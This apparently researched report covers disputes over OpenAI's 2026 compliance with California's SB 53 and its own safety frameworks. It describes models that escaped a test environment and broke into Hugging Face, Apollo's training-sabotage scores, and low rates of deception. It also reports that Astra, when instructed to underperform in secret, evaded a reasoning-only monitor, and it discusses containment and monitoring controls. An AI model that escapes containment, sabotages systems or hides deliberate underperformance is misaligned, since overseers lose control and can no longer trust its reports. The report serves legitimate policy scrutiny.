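Two outside groups reported related findings. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model made progress on difficult hacking tasks and found new results after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested whether the model could sabotage another model's training. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, against 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and did better than human experts. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that "rely primarily on inability", as OpenAI's argument about autonomy did.

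Other results favoured OpenAI. The model failed two Cyber Range scenarios that required it to evade defences or hijack network infrastructure. It also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage attack under realistic constraints. Apollo's sabotage tasks were short, and its researchers had explicitly told the model to do harm. When they looked for deception more generally, they found low but nonzero rates of it.

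On this evidence, nobody could say with confidence whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and that uncertainty is enough for the third step of The Midas Project's argument. OpenAI also rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out the capability, but went without misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading.

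### Johnston's "low floor"

OpenAI published its clarification on the day it released the model and left revising the framework for later. Johnston told Nolan that the potential violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said the law only requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", follow it and be honest about it, and that the company can change the plan when it needs to.

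OpenAI could therefore have easily avoided the dispute by adding the condition about autonomy to the framework and publishing its reasons before using the model widely. This would also have exposed the weakness of the law, because OpenAI could then have used the same model with the same protections without breaking any rule. The public would have gained notice of the change and a chance to object. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

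### Legal force and enforcement

The Preparedness Framework was most likely the document with legal force in February. SB 53 was already in force, and OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements, until May, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Nolan's report treated the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding. In its reply, OpenAI disputed what the framework required but did not argue that it was the wrong document.

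OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", and that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process". A court would first have to decide what the framework meant. If OpenAI's process applied the wrong rule, having completed it would be a weak defence. An honest misreading might not be enough either, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements about compliance.

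No court appears to have been asked to.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but would not say whether it was investigating. As Gallagher pointed out, no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships. The state has not announced any penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over a different event. That July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had reached the internet from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) gives the state's two main grounds as public nuisance and unfair competition. In an allegation that resembles Johnston's, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other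 Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

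## The 2026 disputes over the Critical threshold and missing risk tiers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Johnston thought the models might be ones that OpenAI had promised to stop developing. Two months later The Midas Project separately accused OpenAI of not publishing the risk ratings described in the document the company wrote to comply with SB 53.

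### The Critical definition and the promise to halt

Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI restated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026):

- it can find previously unknown flaws and build working exploits for them (known as "zero-days"), "of all severity levels", in many hardened real-world critical systems, with no human help;
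- it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

"Hardened" means specially protected against attack. OpenAI promised that if a model reached this level, the company would "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard."

The word "specified" weakens the promise, because OpenAI need only halt development until it has decided what the safeguards should be, not until they are in place. The framework does separately require safeguards while OpenAI develops a Critical model.

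### Whether the models in the breach were Critical

On whether the unreleased model met the criteria, Johnston told Nolan (2026), "I think a plain reading of it would say yes." He noted that the system had operated independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. The article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, misspells his name as Johnson. Calvin, of Encode, also thought the model appeared to meet the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that.

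Johnston could see how OpenAI might disagree. He didn't know whether the exploits in the breach satisfied the phrase "of all severity levels". OpenAI might reasonably want to see a more serious exploit first, such as one that gives an attacker control of the kernel, the core of an operating system.

His doubt applies only to the condition about zero-days. The condition about novel attacks has no severity requirement, and it fits the breach better because the models found their own way to a target that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI could still dispute that the models were Critical. A High model can already carry out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, so a successful break-in alone doesn't show that a model is Critical. The classification also depends on how well Hugging Face had protected itself and how original the attack was. Johnston's reading is plausible, but the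 public facts in July did not prove it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

OpenAI did not answer that question in July. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, described another model, Astra, as the first OpenAI had designated Critical, so neither model in the breach had that rating. Neither post explained why the unreleased model, the one Calvin had asked about, fell short of Critical.

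Later tests support the High rating for Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which models tried to break through software like that used to contain them. Sol succeeded against one of 22 targets and Astra against ten. The security company Irregular found a similar gap on real software and hardware, where Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra 86.

The Astra results also show how much judgement goes into the rating. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, yet OpenAI rated Astra Critical, partly because of tests by its own experts. In one test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to take control of its kernel within 12 hours. This is close to the evidence Johnston had guessed OpenAI would want.

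### The question about February's safeguards

Johnston also returned to his February complaint, which OpenAI had answered by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy and so did not need misalignment safeguards. He told Nolan that the model that attacked Hugging Face clearly had such autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now".

In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had also run the test without the safeguards it already used in its public products. It later wrote that, judging by retrospective tests, those safeguards would have prevented the breach.

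OpenAI could still argue that it broke no rule. The framework requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", and a company testing a model's hacking ability is arguably not deploying it. This reading is fair, but it leaves a serious gap. Testers may deliberately remove a model's restraints to find out how dangerous it is, and a containment failure could do the most damage during such tests.

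By September OpenAI accepted that it needed the safeguards for Astra. It wrote in the system card that the framework required them for internal use because of the model's hacking ability and its "ability to act autonomously", which is consistent with the reading OpenAI gave in February. OpenAI said it now monitored all of Astra's tool use, had staff on call to stop a task, and ran alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it. But it did not say in the card how much autonomy triggers the requirement, so the dispute could recur with a model less capable than Astra.

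### What OpenAI paused

After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which it said had played no part in the breach. It announced this the next day, along with stricter controls such as isolated test environments and encryption of the model. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls.

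The largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as the framework requires for release. It released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra.

These measures take up OpenAI's time and computing power. The Next Web reported that one new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing needed. In mid-August, the safety lead Mia Glaese said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

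Still, OpenAI allowed development of Astra to continue where the work met the stricter controls. The framework's wording probably permitted this, because OpenAI had listed the controls by the time it announced the possible Critical rating. It is harder to tell whether the list amounted to a "Critical standard", because OpenAI described its measures but did not set out a general level of protection that an outsider could use to judge them.

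OpenAI was also more cautious about Astra than about the unreleased model in the breach. It took precautions with Astra because it could not rule out the Critical rating. It did not publicly explain how it had ruled out that rating for the unreleased model, even though that model had just helped break into another company, which is at least as good a reason for caution as a high test score.

### The plan to rewrite the framework

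On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* attributed the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in the existing document, which mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI planned to involve outside organisations. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July and described the move as streamlining before a possible stock market listing.

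The timing is awkward, but there are good reasons to rewrite the framework, because the breach happened during a test and the 2025 version concentrates on how OpenAI uses and releases its models. A new version could add rules for testing and training or soften the promise to halt. Nobody outside OpenAI can know which until the company publishes it.

No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026, and The Midas Project does not seem to have commented on the plan. OpenAI has published parts of its new approach separately. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training a model by rewarding good results). OpenAI said there that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*,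 from November, describes how OpenAI contains models during research and monitors them in use.

OpenAI also announced a pilot in which four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes and publishing results. The pilot partly makes up for the audit promise that OpenAI dropped in 2025, and could be more useful than a new promise about OpenAI's own checks.

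### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May. In it, OpenAI explains how it meets its legal duties. It also designates the document as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the safety framework it needs under the European Union's code of practice for AI.

By July, SB 53 probably no longer required OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework, including its promise to halt. The new document has no such promise. Its highest cybersecurity rating, Tier 3, has almost the same definition as Critical, but OpenAI commits only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Forlini reported that OpenAI had committed to different safeguards for each tier, but the text contains only a general promise of "appropriate" measures suited to the model's abilities.

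The document covers four kinds of risk. The Preparedness Framework already included cyber offence and weapons of mass destruction in some form. Harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, so it is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI removed in 2025. OpenAI probably brought it back because of the European code, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. OpenAI set no numbered tiers for manipulation and repeated its 2025 argument that measures such as monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand.

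Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations where someone has strongly prompted it. A Tier 2 model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several methods of detection. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is escaping human control.

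### The missing ratings

In September The Midas Project reported that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, the three major releases since May. It accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Johnston told Forlini that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

The system cards support the basic finding. OpenAI rated the models under the Preparedness Framework in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and it did the same for Astra. But the Astra card shows that Forlini goes too far in saying that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the four categories.

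| Risk category | Numbered tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Critical, which closely matches Tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three, mainly about biological and chemical threats | High for biological and chemical threats, which closely matches Tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No rating |
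| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Below High for self-improvement; many tests of alignment and monitoring, but no overall rating |

Readers can work out the missing tiers for cyber offence and biological weapons from the other ratings, so their absence makes little practical difference. The same is not true of loss of control. OpenAI published a lot of evidence on that risk, some of it worrying. In one experiment, researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

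Other results were more reassuring. When researchers told Astra to sabotage OpenAI's systems during a coding task, a specialised monitor with access to all its actions caught nearly every attempt. Astra also obeyed restrictions more often than Sol in ordinary tests, so it may be both less inclined to misbehave and better at hiding it when it does. Tier 2 looks like the closest match, though the evidence about deliberate underperformance could support Tier 3. If OpenAI published a tier, readers would know how it had weighed these results.

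It is less clear whether the omission broke the law. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and warned that most of the loss-of-control tiers might change substantially. It promised to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, but did not promise to publish each tier. No tier exists for manipulation, so OpenAI could not have published one.

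But OpenAI also wrote, without any proviso, that when it decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". If OpenAI followed this procedure, it should have had a loss-of-control tier for each of the three models. SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its assessments and their results, and a summary without that tier seems incomplete. The Midas Project therefore has a good case on loss of control but a weak one on manipulation.

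OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This doesn't explain the missing tiers. OpenAI chose the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so following the Preparedness Framework does not show that it followed the one it chose. The Preparedness Framework also has a Tracked Category only for self-improvement, not for loss of control as a whole.

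Months earlier, Gallagher had written that an auditor would probably find Anthropic had followed its own SB 53 document, because Anthropic had designed it to be easy to comply with. OpenAI's document also leaves the company plenty of freedom, and OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute by adding a few lines to each system card.

### How officials responded

Officials acted on the breach much sooner than on the paperwork. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general, not including California's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company may have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. They told OpenAI to keep all relevant records and protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it ran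 such tests in a controlled way.

That last request conflicts with the Preparedness Framework. Stopping such tests would have removed the danger they pose, but OpenAI needs them to find out whether a model is Critical. After the letter, it continued to test Astra's hacking ability in what it described as more isolated environments.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the added cost could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the rules might also be necessary. His concern depends on California extending the new rules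 to smaller companies, since SB 53's heaviest duties now apply only to large developers.

The proposal addresses OpenAI's failure in July to monitor a model it was testing. It would not settle the disputes with The Midas Project over who decides whether a company has reached its own threshold and what the company must publish about its conclusions.

California's lawsuit in November also concerned the breach. As of early December, the state does not appear to have taken action under SB 53 over the missing risk tiers. If a court agreed with The Midas Project that there were three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million.
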